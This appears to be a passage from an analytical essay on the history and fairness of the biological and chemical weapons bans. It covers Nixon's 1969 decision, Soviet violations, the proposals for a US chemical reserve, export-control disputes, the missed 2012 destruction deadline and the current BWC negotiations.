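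His suspicion fits the United States much better than Britain, which had destroyed its chemical stockpile by 1956 and so had no arsenal of its own to protect. Mulley's hope of getting one agreement quickly seems enough to explain the British proposal. Washington's argument about verification may have been sincere, but it also protected a programme that the defence secretary's office had just recommended keeping.

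The Soviet Union gave way in March 1971 and accepted a biological treaty as a first step. The committee soon agreed on a text, and the BWC opened for signature in April 1972. States worried about leaving out chemical weapons got Article IX, which committed the parties to continue negotiating on them.

Those negotiations took another two decades. In 1972 the Soviet bloc proposed a chemical convention that copied the biological one, including its reliance on complaints to the Security Council instead of inspections. Most Western governments refused. The Soviet Union first accepted regular on-site inspection of the destruction of stocks in 1982, and moved much further on verification in 1987. The order of the treaties fits the military-utility explanation. Governments banned biological weapons first and chemical weapons 21 years later, and they have never agreed on an equal ban on nuclear weapons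 that includes the states that have them.

### Did biological weapons work?

American forces tested biological weapons over the Pacific in 1964, five years before Nixon called them unpredictable. Tucker describes twenty night-time trials, called Operation Shady Grove. A jet released a mist of infectious bacteria, which the wind carried towards caged monkeys on five tugboats up to 100 miles away. In the largest trial, a cloud 32 miles long travelled more than 60 miles before it stopped being infectious. The trials showed that one aircraft could infect the population of an entire city.

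Tucker therefore considers Nixon's stated reasons "demonstrably false". Field trials had shown that the agents behaved fairly predictably in a wide range of weather. He argues that the fear of global epidemics was also misplaced, because none of the diseases in the American arsenal spread from person to person. Meselson had told the senators that military planners chose diseases that don't spread this way, though he warned that nobody could be absolutely sure they wouldn't. Nixon's warning still reasonably described what another country might do with smallpox or plague.

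The Pacific trials showed that biological weapons could kill on a huge scale, which weakens Nixon's and the NSC staff's claim that these weapons were unreliable. But the trials did not show that the United States needed them, because the results do not affect the staff's other two objections. A bomber that can infect a city duplicates one that can destroy it with a nuclear weapon, except that the victims fall ill days later and the enemy's forces can keep fighting in the meantime.

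Britain's wartime experience supports this reading. In the spring of 1944, before anyone had an atomic bomb, Churchill asked the United States for 500,000 anthrax bombs to use against Germany if Hitler started germ warfare. Anthrax was then one of the few means of retaliating on that scale. By 1969 both Britain and the United States had nuclear weapons, and both wanted to ban biological ones.

But nuclear weapons cannot be the whole reason. In March 1933, twelve years before Hiroshima, Britain submitted a draft disarmament convention that allowed states to retaliate with gas but banned the use of biological weapons without exception. Governments were already more willing to give up biological weapons than gas. Lele (2025), in *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention*, attributes this to the First World War, in which gas caused enormous casualties while German agents achieved little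 by infecting Allied livestock with anthrax.

### The Soviet Union signed and carried on

The Soviet Union signed the BWC in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme. The programme had begun in 1928, according to Tucker, and eventually dwarfed every other country's. Much of the later work took place in nominally civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. The West learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted its existence in 1992.

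The Soviet Union is the hardest case for the military-utility explanation, because it had thousands of nuclear warheads and accepted an equal ban on a weapon it evidently valued. The NSC staff had written in 1969 that no nation was known to consider biological weapons an important part of its security. Either they were wrong about the Soviet Union or its leaders changed their minds soon afterwards.

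The low-utility explanation could still hold if Moscow never really accepted the ban. This defense is partly fair, because a treaty without inspectors lets a government sign without giving anything up. But low utility is then a condition for great powers to obey an equal ban, and they may sign one for other reasons, such as the hope that their rivals will obey it. The few Soviet documents now public do not establish what the leadership intended in March 1971, when it accepted a separate biological treaty.

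Regis considers Nixon's renunciation naive because of the Soviet violations. Tucker finds this too harsh. He thinks the United States lost little it needed, and that many more states would have built biological weapons if the Americans had kept theirs. Nobody can check the claim about other states, because it concerns programmes that never existed, but his point about American losses follows from the NSC staff's analysis. If biological weapons were a poor means of retaliation, a Soviet arsenal was no reason for the United States to keep one.

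### Who has used gas, and against whom?

Some governments have found chemical weapons useful. Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops during their 1980–1988 war, and in March 1988 it killed thousands of Kurdish civilians with gas at Halabja. Syria's government killed hundreds of people with sarin in the suburbs of Damascus in August 2013. It joined the CWC that autumn under threat of American air strikes, but international inspectors later found that its air force had continued to use sarin and chlorine.

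Earlier cases look similar. Italy used mustard gas in Abyssinia in 1935 and 1936 to protect its advancing columns, and Japan used various chemical agents in China from 1937. There is substantial but inconclusive evidence that Egypt used gas in Yemen in the 1960s. The victims in these wars had little protection and could not retaliate with chemical weapons. In Europe during the Second World War, both sides had gas, and neither used it on a significant scale. Bernauer lists mutual deterrence, generals' doubts about the weapon and the Geneva Protocol as possible reasons.

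These cases refute the simple claim that states banned chemical weapons because they did not work. But the military-utility explanation is about great powers, and gas is least useful to armies that fight well-equipped opponents or have better weapons of their own. Iraq and Syria had no nuclear weapons, and their enemies often had no gas masks. The United States could use conventional weapons or a nuclear threat to achieve what Saddam Hussein achieved with gas. The ban on gas therefore burdened weaker states more than the strongest ones, although its text treated all states alike.

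Syria's case also shows that a state can join a ban on a weapon it still wants and then not comply. The threat of force brought Syria into the chemical weapons treaty, and the government declared and gave up most of its stockpile. But it still found the weapons useful, so it hid some and continued its chemical attacks.

### Moral revulsion

Many people think states gave up chemical and biological weapons because they found them abhorrent. The political scientist Richard Price developed this idea in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), and Nina Tannenwald made a related argument about nuclear weapons in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). A taboo in this sense is a shared belief that using a weapon is wrong in itself, whatever the military advantage.

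Revulsion certainly came before the treaties. States condemned poison in war in the Brussels Declaration of 1874 and in the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907. These did not prevent the use of gas in the First World War, where it caused about 1.3 million casualties and 100,000 deaths, but horror at this led to the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Zanders notes in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025) that most countries and legal scholars now regard the protocol as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined.

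Regis rejects the moral explanation, arguing that dying of an infection is no worse than dying of a bullet wound or radiation. He thinks states have avoided biological weapons because the weapons are silent and slow, and so can't frighten an enemy into surrender with a visible display of force. Tucker replies that an invisible threat may be more frightening, and mentions veterans of the 1991 Gulf War who found the danger of an Iraqi germ attack among the most stressful parts of their service. He believes a deep human aversion to poison and disease has held states back. Regis may be right about suffering, but that doesn't refute Tucker's explanation, since people can have a strong aversion without a consistent reason for it.

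The declassified papers show how revulsion affected the American decision. The NSC staff weighed each option's military advantages against its "political costs", meaning how other governments and the public would react. For biological weapons, they expected a strong reaction and almost no military advantage. The administration kept its chemical retaliation programme despite the expected reaction because it saw a military advantage in it.

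A taboo on use also cannot explain why nuclear weapons were not banned for everyone. If Tannenwald is right, a taboo on using them developed over the decades after 1945, yet nuclear states have kept their weapons. States can threaten to use a weapon that they would be ashamed to use, and nuclear deterrence consists of such threats. Governments seem to have extended the taboo from use to possession only for weapons they did not need as a deterrent. Even the Geneva Protocol initially followed this pattern, since some forty states reserved the right to respond in kind to a gas attack.

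### Verification and the "poor man's atomic bomb"

Ease of inspection does not explain why governments banned biological and chemical weapons for everyone but not nuclear weapons. Biological weapons are extremely hard to monitor, because a small laboratory can grow the germs and the same equipment makes vaccines. Mulley told the Commons in July 1969 that no advance inspection could guarantee the absence of illicit production of either chemical or biological weapons (Hansard). The United States made the same objection decades later when it rejected a proposed inspection protocol for the BWC. Dando and Whitby (2025) quote its view that the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance.

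Ease of inspection did not decide which weapons governments banned first. Nuclear material is much easier to track than biological or chemical agents, and IAEA inspectors have tracked it in most countries since the 1970s. However, checking that a nuclear power has scrapped its last warhead would be harder than checking a civilian reactor, and a few hidden warheads would matter a great deal.

Verification did affect the terms on which states would ban weapons that still had some value. Britain and the United States could accept a biological ban without inspectors because they thought a cheat would gain little, but they would not accept a chemical ban on the same terms. The more useful a weapon is, the more a state loses if its rival cheats, and the more inspection it will demand before disarming. Verification and military utility are therefore complementary explanations.

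Another possible motive was fear that weaker countries might acquire biological weapons. These weapons were cheap, and the NSC staff thought that virtually any industrial nation could make them. Tucker finds it plausible that American planners worried about a "poor man's atomic bomb", with which a poor country could counter the American nuclear arsenal. On this view, Nixon's announcement was meant to mislead other governments into thinking that biological weapons were not worth the trouble, although the United States knew from its trials that they could kill on a huge scale.

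If this is right, the equal ban served much the same purpose as the NPT, because it preserved the lead of nuclear-armed states by banning a cheaper means of mass destruction. The motive is credible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The NSC staff called biological weapons inexpensive, but did not cite the risk of other countries copying the United States as a reason to give them up. A government mainly worried about secret programmes in poor countries might also have pressed harder for a way to detect them.

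### Is low utility necessary or sufficient?

Low military value was not enough to get biological weapons banned. Most governments thought little of them after the First World War, and Lele argues that they made little effort to control them because of this. Several then developed such weapons in the 1930s and 1940s. The American programme lasted for more than 25 years, partly through bureaucratic momentum. In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969), Nixon complained that nobody had conducted a review comparable to his own for over 15 years. It took a new president, the controversy over Vietnam and a British draft treaty to turn American doubts about biological weapons into a decision to abandon them.

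The Soviet Union showed that a state may sign a ban on weapons it still considers useful. But low utility does seem close to necessary for a great power to actually disarm. No great power is known to have destroyed a whole class of weapons under an equal ban while its leaders still thought them essential. Only two such bans have great powers among their members, though, and the chemical ban is hard to interpret. The American case for keeping nerve gas assumed a war against Soviet forces in Europe. By the time the CWC opened for signature in January 1993, the Soviet Union no longer existed, and Moscow had already accepted inspections. Either change could have made the ban acceptable to Washington, and they came within a few years of each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

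A weapon can also become more useful again after governments have signed a ban. Within a decade of the BWC, genetic engineering had raised the possibility of new and more effective biological weapons. Such advances can undermine an equal ban that depends only on the weapon being useless. This problem would be worse for AI, because its military uses are changing much faster.

A weapon's low military value can explain why great powers were willing to give it up, but the terms were equal only because other states insisted on it. A state that can do without a weapon might still prefer to keep it and forbid it to others. The United States came close to this at the 1925 Geneva conference, when it proposed a ban on exporting chemical weapons. Many governments objected that this would favour countries that already had the weapons or could make them, and the conference instead banned everyone from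 using them. Proposals in the 1980s to let some states keep chemical stocks met similar resistance.

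## How close did the chemical ban come to having two tiers?

Two governments tried to keep some chemical weapons under the coming ban. In 1987 France proposed letting every member hold a small stock while the superpowers destroyed their large ones. In 1989 the United States asked to keep about 500 tons until every country able to make chemical weapons had joined. Both plans failed, but the American one would have created two classes of member, and both superpowers were committed to it from June 1990 to May 1991.

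Both plans conflicted with the draft treaty in Geneva. Negotiators at the Conference on Disarmament had agreed on its structure in 1984. Under the draft, states would stop making chemical weapons as soon as the treaty took effect and destroy all their stocks within ten years, with no provision for keeping any after that.

### France's stockpile for everyone

The ten-year destruction period worried countries with small arsenals. Suppose one country has 40,000 tons of chemical agent and its neighbour has 400, and each destroys a tenth of its original stock every year. After five years the first still has 20,000 tons, while the second has 200, which may be too few to deter anyone. Bernauer notes that diplomats widely accepted this concern as legitimate.

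On 11 June 1987, France proposed in *Working paper on the maintenance of security balance among all the parties* that any member could keep or build a chemical "security stockpile" of about 1,000 to 2,000 tons. Each member could store its stockpile at undeclared sites and produce it at a single plant open to international inspectors, but would have to destroy it in the last two years of the ten-year destruction period. Countries with the largest arsenals would have to reduce them first.

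The plan was equal on paper, since France and Brazil would have had the same rights. But giving every state the right to acquire chemical weapons would have encouraged them all to do so. Most other delegations raised this objection and added that the plan would complicate inspection.

They also had reason to wonder about French motives. The French parliament had passed a defence plan for 1987 to 1992 that included developing a chemical warfare capability, and some observers took the paper as a sign that France already had such weapons or intended to make them. President François Mitterrand withdrew the proposal at the UN General Assembly in September 1988 and said that France had no chemical weapons. He still refused to accept a lower status than other countries. He later said that, as long as France had the money and technology, "We will not deprive ourselves of any type of weapon held by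 other powers."

After the French failure, any government that wanted a reserve had to choose between letting every member have one, which would spread chemical weapons, and limiting reserves to the existing possessors, which would discriminate in the same way as the NPT. The United States chose to limit them to existing possessors.

### Pakistan's warning

Some developing countries had feared this before Washington proposed it. In May 1989 Ahmad Kamal, Pakistan's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, wrote in his article *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Kamal 1989) that developing countries' greatest fear was another "non-proliferation" treaty that created "two classes of states". Such a treaty would legitimise the stockpiles of the "responsible" developed countries, and the "irresponsible" developing ones would have to accept this.

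Much of the article concerned other kinds of inequality. Western governments had begun coordinating export controls on chemicals that could be made into weapons, and Kamal feared that a treaty regime would keep ordinary chemical technology from poorer countries. He expected the great powers to ask for permanent seats on the treaty's executive council, or for more influence because of their large chemical industries. He also reported that some Middle Eastern governments resented having to give up chemical weapons while a neighbour, plainly Israel, faced less pressure over its nuclear option.

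Pakistan may have had its own interest to protect. In March 1991 the US director of naval intelligence listed it among 14 countries outside NATO and the Warsaw Pact that probably had an offensive chemical capability. GAO's *Arms Control* (1991), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, includes the list. That assessment may have been wrong, since Pakistan is not among the eight countries that later declared chemical weapons.

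According to the same report, Washington could not ignore such complaints because the number of countries with confirmed chemical warfare programmes had risen from about five in 1984 to more than 20 in 1991. A treaty that these countries refused to join would have achieved little.

### The American reserve

President George H. W. Bush announced the American plan at the UN General Assembly on 25 September 1989. The United States would destroy nearly all its chemical weapons if the Soviet Union also joined the treaty, but would keep the last of them until every country capable of making such weapons had signed. Edward Rowny, who advised Bush on arms control, later described the remaining 500 tons, about 2% of the American stock, as "insurance". The government wanted to be able to retaliate in kind if a country outside the treaty attacked with gas.

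The Pentagon planned to fill this reserve with newly made weapons. Its secret *Report on Plans for Modernizing a Substantially Reduced Binary Stockpile* (Department of Defense, 1989) concerned binary weapons, in which two less toxic chemicals mix to form nerve agent on the way to the target. One version of the 500-ton reserve had about 38,000 artillery shells, 2,400 rockets and 2,500 bombs. Only the shell was in production. Commanders most wanted the bomb, called Bigeye, but Congress had twice refused to pay for its production.

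On 1 June 1990 Bush and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed an *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1990) on destroying chemical weapons. It had a timetable with four steps:

- Each side would destroy at least half its stock by the end of 1999.
- Each would have no more than 5,000 tons by the end of 2002.
- Each would have no more than 500 tons by the end of the eighth year after the worldwide treaty took effect.
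- The treaty's members would then hold a special conference to decide whether enough countries had joined for possessors to destroy the rest over the next two years.

The two governments also agreed that complete destruction would require a majority vote of the members attending. That majority would have to include every attending state that had declared before 31 December 1991 that it possessed chemical weapons, had signed the treaty within 30 days of its opening, and had become a member within a year of its entry into force. The United States and the Soviet Union were the only declared possessors when Bernauer finished his study in December 1989, so either could have blocked the final step.

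This would have given the treaty two tiers. If the United States and Brazil had swapped places, Brazil would have had 500 tons of nerve gas and a veto over giving it up. The date in the voting rule resembled the NPT's cut-off but was less rigid, because a government with a secret chemical arsenal still had nineteen months to admit to it and get a veto too.

The reserve was supposed to be temporary, but Bush's original condition might never have been met. GAO reported that some countries able to make chemical weapons were unlikely to ratify while their neighbours had nuclear weapons. Egypt, Israel and North Korea are still outside the treaty, so the United States could still have its 500 tons if it had held to the condition. The 1990 agreement was more flexible, because the special conference could decide that participation was "sufficient" even if some countries had not joined. The conference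 would have met in 2005, when the same three countries and Syria were all outside the treaty, so either possessor would have had a defensible reason to vote no.

### What Bush gave up in May 1991

Bush abandoned the reserve on 13 May 1991. His *Statement on Chemical Weapons* (Bush 1991) committed the United States "unconditionally" to destroying all its stocks within ten years of the treaty's entry into force. He also gave up the right to use chemical weapons "for any reason, including retaliation", once the treaty was in force. The United States had until then reserved the right to retaliate with gas, so this promise was at least as large a change as the first.

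He kept some pressure on countries that might refuse to join. The United States would propose that members stop trading with non-members in materials related to chemical weapons. This penalty for outsiders replaced a privilege for some members, and any country could escape it by joining. Developing countries could still complain about restrictions on trade, but signing the treaty would no longer put them in a lower class of members.

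After the concession, governments still disagreed about the executive council, who would pay for inspectors, and "challenge inspections", in which one member can demand a search of a suspected site in another. Poorer countries did not want to help pay for watching the superpowers destroy their arsenals. The treaty nevertheless opened for signature twenty months after the concession, and it did not allow any country to keep a reserve.

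### Why did he give it up?

Objections in Geneva were clearly part of the reason. The Bush administration admitted that the reserve had been extremely unpopular with delegates and that only the Soviet Union had endorsed it, according to *International Chemical-Arms Ban Draws Closer*, published in The Christian Science Monitor three days after the announcement. American allies also opposed it. The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, so the United States could not outvote its critics. Bush presented his new policy as a way to speed up the talks.

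Fairness was only one of the objections to an American reserve, which would also have given other governments an excuse to keep or build their own. An ally could worry about this without minding a privilege for Washington. Kamal's article shows that discrimination was a serious grievance for developing countries, but it doesn't show how much that grievance influenced the White House compared with the risk of a useless treaty. Rowny thought Bush had "succumbed to media pressure", but his account is not entirely reliable. He also says that the new promise depended on other chemical producers signing, which is the condition Bush had just dropped.

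Bush began with the Gulf War, which had ended ten weeks earlier. He said it had shown that "unscrupulous regimes" would threaten innocent people with chemical weapons as long as the world allowed such weapons to exist. This explains why he wanted a treaty soon. Spring (1991), in *Four Principles for Curtailing The Proliferation of Biological and Chemical Arms*, also traces his initiatives partly to the wartime fear of an Iraqi attack on American troops. But fear of Iraqi gas could equally have been a reason to keep the means to retaliate.

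Many observers drew a different lesson from the war, according to the Monitor. The United States had used conventional weapons to defeat an enemy known to use gas, so it did not need 500 tons of nerve agent. The war made it easier to argue that America could do without gas but did not prove it, because Iraq never used its chemical weapons against the coalition and nobody knew why. Admiral David Jeremiah, the second most senior American officer, thought the Iraqis might have stored them too far from the front to distribute them in time. The United States also still had its own chemical arsenal during the war, so an advocate of deterrence could have argued that this was why Iraq held back.

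The end of the Cold War affected the size of the cuts more than the decision to go to zero. American plans for chemical war had assumed a large conflict, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff still wanted more than 8,000 tons in 1989. Better relations with Moscow made it possible to agree on 5,000 tons and then on 500. Yet both superpowers still wrote the reserve into their agreement seven months after the Berlin Wall fell. They justified it by the danger from third countries, which the end of the Cold War had not removed.

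The age of the weapons had a similar effect. In 1985 Congress had made the destruction of the army's older lethal chemical weapons by 1994 a condition of assembling new ones, and the army later postponed the date. The Department of Defense's *Chemical Weapons Demilitarization Concept Plan* said that the existing programme could meet Bush's 1989 offer with little change. Much of what he had offered to destroy was therefore already due to be incinerated. Soviet officials also said in August 1990 that 10,000 of their country's 40,000 tonnes were obsolete, according to the news chronology printed with Cooper (1990), *Inspections on Request*.

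Ageing also made the last 500 tons less attractive. The Pentagon had planned to fill the reserve with new weapons, but Congress would not pay to produce the new bomb, and the 1990 agreement would have prohibited further production once it took effect. That left the artillery shells already made and some older munitions. The Pentagon considered the older munitions a poor substitute, partly because modern aircraft could not carry the older bombs.

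Delegates had disliked the reserve since 1989, the Cold War was largely over by the middle of 1990, and the stocks had been deteriorating for years. The Gulf War was the main new event between the US-Soviet agreement and Bush's reversal, so it probably explains why he gave way when he did. He probably gave up the reserve in particular because of the delegates' objections, since Moscow had accepted it and he had little other reason to surrender it. This judgement is based on public statements, press reports and a memoir, not on internal papers like those on Nixon's decision in 1969.

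The strength of the objectors' case does not fully explain their success. Non-nuclear states had made much the same complaint in 1967 and got Article VI, which set no deadline for disarmament. In 1991 the complaint succeeded against a possessor that was already scrapping most of its chemical arsenal and had just won a war without using it. Complaints of discrimination seem much more likely to remove a privilege that its holder values only slightly than one it considers vital.

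### A chemical treaty modelled on the NPT

The idea of two tiers came back after the treaty was signed. In June 1994 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, urged the US Senate to demand a new treaty modelled on the NPT, in which the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would be "weapons states", allowed to keep chemical arms. The foundation credits its paper, *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, to Rebarber (1994), but its analyst Baker Spring signed the text.

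Spring argued that the United States had worldwide military responsibilities and was more likely than other countries to face a gas attack, so a treaty that gave it the same duties as Costa Rica made no sense. He also noted that the Soviet Union had violated the equal ban on biological weapons from the start, while under the NPT only a handful of countries beyond the permitted five had nuclear weapons. Finally, each permanent member of the Security Council can veto action against itself, so he thought it better to make their chemical weapons legal than to have a rule that nobody could enforce against them.

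The comparison with the BWC is partly fair, but the CWC has many inspectors and the BWC has none. Spring's choice of weapons states is harder to defend. His treaty would have given Britain and France a right to chemical arsenals, though neither had an acknowledged one, and would have required India and South Korea to destroy theirs. He also wanted American chemical weapons to deter Russia, among others, but his treaty would have made Russia's arsenal legal too.

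By then 157 countries had signed the convention, and reopening it to create two tiers would have meant asking nearly all of them to accept a lower status than they had just negotiated. The US Senate approved the treaty in April 1997 without asking for a separate class of states that could keep chemical weapons.

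## Do the chemical and biological bans treat their members equally in practice?

No member of the CWC or the BWC has a right to the banned weapons, so the main complaint about the NPT, that it lets some members have weapons it forbids to others, does not apply. Members still complain of discrimination in how governments apply the rules and in who benefits from them, and they have argued longest about trade.

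### Export controls

Both treaties forbid members to help anyone make the banned weapons, but also require them to leave peaceful trade and research alone. These promises can conflict because much of the equipment for making chemical and biological weapons also has civilian uses. Article X of the BWC gives every member a right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. Under Article XI of the CWC, members agree to avoid hampering each other's economic or technological development, and to review their export rules to fit the convention's aims.

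The dispute is mainly about the Australia Group, an informal club of supplier governments. Zanders and French (1999), in *Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, trace the group to 1985, when it became clear that Iraq was using gas against Iran and had acquired most of its means of producing it from Western companies. The group agrees on a list of sensitive chemicals, and each government controls their export under its own law. The list includes chemicals that the CWC leaves unrestricted, and in principle the controls cover exports to the convention's members as well as to non-members.

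Developing countries argue that states which have joined the CWC and accepted inspectors should not face extra restrictions. Suppliers reply that Article I forbids them to assist a weapons programme "in any way", and that the convention lets them decide how to comply. Both readings are reasonable.

The trade promise matters because some countries get little else from joining. A state with no chemically armed enemy gains no security from the CWC but still must pay its share of the costs. Zanders and French think Article XI may be the only reason many such countries joined, and note that several Central African governments stressed it when signing. This evidence is weak, since governments that want technology have an incentive to say they joined for it.

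It is also unclear how much legitimate trade the controls prevent. As *BWC Article X* (2025) explains, each member decides for itself what the article requires, so there is no agreed standard for judging complaints. Cuba, Iran and Venezuela complain most often, particularly about American sanctions. But when researchers interviewed 48 diplomats and other specialists in 2024 and early 2025, most supported export controls. Several, including at least one from a non-aligned country, thought the controls helped trade by reassuring sellers. Some pointed to figures showing that sanctions led to very few refusals, but those figures leave out orders never placed because the supplier wanted to avoid trouble. One expert described serious obstacles to getting supplies for vaccine research.

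The complaint about secrecy is easier to support, because the Australia Group does not tell outsiders why its members refuse a sale. A rejected buyer therefore cannot contest the decision or fix whatever caused it. Some governments want a body within the BWC to rule on refusals. Suppliers object that this would give other countries power over their security decisions.

India's position shows how this inequality differs from the NPT's. India (2025) called for "non-discriminatory" implementation of the CWC at the UN in October 2025, and said in the same speech that it participated in the relevant export-control regimes. A country subject to export restrictions can thus later join the countries that impose them. India has no comparable way to become a recognised nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, because of the treaty's cut-off date.

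### Seats on the chemical weapons council

The great powers did not get the permanent seats on the Chemical Weapons Convention's executive council that Pakistan's ambassador Ahmad Kamal had feared. Under *Article VIII*, the council's 41 members are elected for two years, but each region normally gives some of its seats to the countries with the largest chemical industries.

| Region | Seats | Of which normally for the largest chemical industries |
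|---|---|---|
| Africa | 9 | 3 |
| Asia | 9 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 3 |
| Western Europe and other states | 10 | 5 |
| Asia and Latin America, in turn | 1 | 0 |

A country with a large industry can therefore expect to sit on the council more often than its neighbours, but once there it has one vote, like every other member. Decisions of substance need two-thirds of the whole council, or 28 votes, so the 16 industrial members could block a decision if they all voted together. They seem unlikely to do so along North–South lines, since 11 of them come from outside the Western group. The ranking also depends on published industrial data, so a country whose industry grows can overtake its neighbours.

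There is a practical case for these seats, because countries with large industries also have more plants to inspect. But governments have also disagreed about how to share out the inspections. The Arms Control Association's *The 2008 Chemical Weapons Convention Review Conference* (2008) describes a debate over about 5,000 plants that did not make the chemicals on the treaty's lists but might be able to. Experts thought 10 to 15% of them would be especially easy to convert to weapons production. The OPCW wanted to inspect more of these plants and concentrate on the riskiest. Some developing countries were wary, because the industry was moving to their part of the world and many of its newer plants were of this kind. Choosing plants by risk looks fair by the swap test, since a German plant with the same equipment would get the same attention, but it would have shifted the burden of inspection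 towards poorer countries just as the old arsenals were disappearing.

### The Security Council's role in the biological ban

The BWC has no council or inspectors of its own, so members take complaints of cheating to the UN Security Council under Article VI. The NPT's five nuclear-weapon states each have a veto there. Any of them can block an investigation of itself or an ally, while Brazil or Nigeria would need one of the five to block an investigation on its behalf.

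The Soviet Union, which ran the largest known secret biological programme while a member of the BWC, had a Security Council veto throughout. The first formal complaint under Article VI came in 2022, when Russia accused the United States of supporting biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. Ukraine and the United States said the laboratories did public health work and that their cooperation had been public for years. The Security Council rejected Russia's request for an investigation. The case is poor evidence that the veto protects violators, because Russia failed to persuade the other members. But even if Russia had won enough votes, the United States could have blocked the investigation alone.

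This inequality comes from the UN Charter, and the BWC's drafters brought it into the treaty by relying on the Security Council. The CWC depends on the Security Council much less. Its executive council, where no member has a veto, handles doubts about compliance and takes only particularly grave and urgent cases to the UN. An equal ban with its own institutions can therefore avoid some of the privileges great powers have elsewhere.

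### The missed deadline of 2012

CWC members could extend the original destruction deadline of 29 April 2007, but "in no case" beyond fifteen years after the treaty took effect, or 29 April 2012. In December 2006, members approved extensions for five of the six countries that then had declared stocks, according to OPCW's *Annual Chemical Weapons Convention Conference Concludes* (2006). Russia and the United States got the full five years.

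It was soon clear that these would not be enough. By November 2007 the six had destroyed only about a third of their declared weapons. Political, technical, financial and legal problems had delayed both large programmes, and some of the plants they needed were barely under construction. American defence officials were already saying they could not finish before 2023, although Congress told them to finish by the end of 2017.

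According to the OPCW, by the end of 2011 the United States had destroyed 90% of its most important category of chemical weapons, Russia 60% and Libya 54%. Iran wanted members to treat a missed deadline as serious non-compliance, which could eventually have led to penalties. American official Donald Mahley had called missing the deadline a "technical violation", caused mainly by unforeseeable difficulties and different in kind from refusing to disarm.

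Members sided with the United States on 1 December 2011 by 101 votes to 1. Horner (2011), in *OPCW Prepares for More Libya Inspections*, reports that Iran cast the only vote against, after calling the American delay "a clear-cut case of non-compliance". The resolution, OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011), granted no further extension, since the treaty did not allow one, but it did not call the late states violators either. It attributed the delay to reasons unrelated to their commitment to disarm, and set conditions for them:

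- They had to finish "in the shortest time possible", at their own expense and under inspection.
- Each had to submit a detailed plan, with a completion date and yearly quantities.
- They had to report on progress at every regular session of the executive council and every annual conference.
- They had to invite council delegations to visit their destruction plants and meet officials and, if possible, members of parliament.

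Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in September 2017, five years late. The United States took until July 2023, more than eleven years after the final deadline, because it first had to build plants in Colorado and Kentucky to destroy its last weapons.

Libya received the same terms, which suggests that this was not favouritism towards the powerful. But Libya is an imperfect test, because a revolution with NATO's support had just replaced its government, and the new government had itself reported more chemical weapons to the inspectors. Nobody knows how members would have treated a small, unfriendly state that missed the deadline. Iran also claimed that the United States secretly planned to keep a stockpile. *U.S. Exercises the Right of Reply to Iran* called this "patently false", and the destruction of the last American chemical weapons proved Iran wrong. Iran was right,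 however, that the United States missed the treaty's final deadline.

The delay mattered less because inspectors could report how many tonnes remained. A government that delayed in order to keep its weapons would have had to explain itself several times a year. Still, Russia and the United States faced no penalty beyond embarrassment and paperwork.

### How do these grievances compare with those over the NPT?

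The equal bans remove the grievance about legal status, but their members still complain about access to technology, as well as seats, procedures and delays. Governments can in principle settle most of these complaints without changing anyone's basic rights, for example by licensing a sale or destroying the last of their chemical shells. The NPT's non-nuclear members object to a legal difference that will remain, however well everyone behaves, unless the nuclear-weapon states agree to end it. They also have many of the same practical complaints, since the NPT's Article IV promises them civil technology that suppliers may refuse to sell.

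The practical complaints can still matter more to the people affected. A health ministry that cannot buy vaccine-making equipment may suffer more from an export refusal than from France having nuclear weapons. Members have not found these complaints easy to settle, although the law would allow it. They have argued about transfers of biological technology for decades, and the issue is now part of the talks on strengthening the BWC.

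### Is the dispute blocking a stronger biological treaty?

In 2022 the BWC's members set up a working group to propose ways to strengthen the convention, including on verification. A promise to create a body for Article X cooperation was key to consensus, according to CBW Events, which publishes the analyst Richard Guthrie's daily reports on the talks. The group is also designing a body to give scientific advice. Negotiators have kept the texts on the two bodies parallel because some delegates insist that cooperation should be as prominent as science.

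Members have the same argument about verification. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that in February the United States proposed limiting future talks on verification to Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require their destruction. Many delegations wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to cover "all provisions", including Article X. Verification would then also examine whether rich countries were sharing technology. In August, India suggested adding that any verification should apply to all members in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner".

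Transfer controls were still "deeply contested" after the August session, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). But delegates did accept a paragraph on trade restrictions after the drafters rewrote it to recall what earlier review conferences had said, though they left part of it open. By the end of the session they had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the whole report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). None of it is final until they accept the complete text.

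The dispute over access is therefore a serious obstacle, but it only partly explains the deadlock. Delegates also disagree about whether verification must be legally binding and what the annual meeting of members may decide. The United States objected to letting non-members of the BWC, such as the European Union, fund cooperation, although every other delegation that spoke wanted a wider pool of donors. Guthrie thinks a few delegations are holding up a package that the vast majority support, and names Iran and Russia as the two that had raised objections in recent sessions.

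A few can do this because the working group decides by consensus, which in effect gives every member a veto. This procedure is fully equal, but it makes agreement much harder. CWC members outvoted Iran over the 2012 deadline, but BWC members cannot outvote a single objector.

The group's last session is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement the process "risks imploding". Some delegates are already talking privately about moving the work to another forum. Guthrie considers the 1925 Geneva Protocol an obvious choice because it has no equivalent of Article X to argue about, although it covers only the use of the weapons.

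## Have the nuclear-weapon states kept their disarmament promise?

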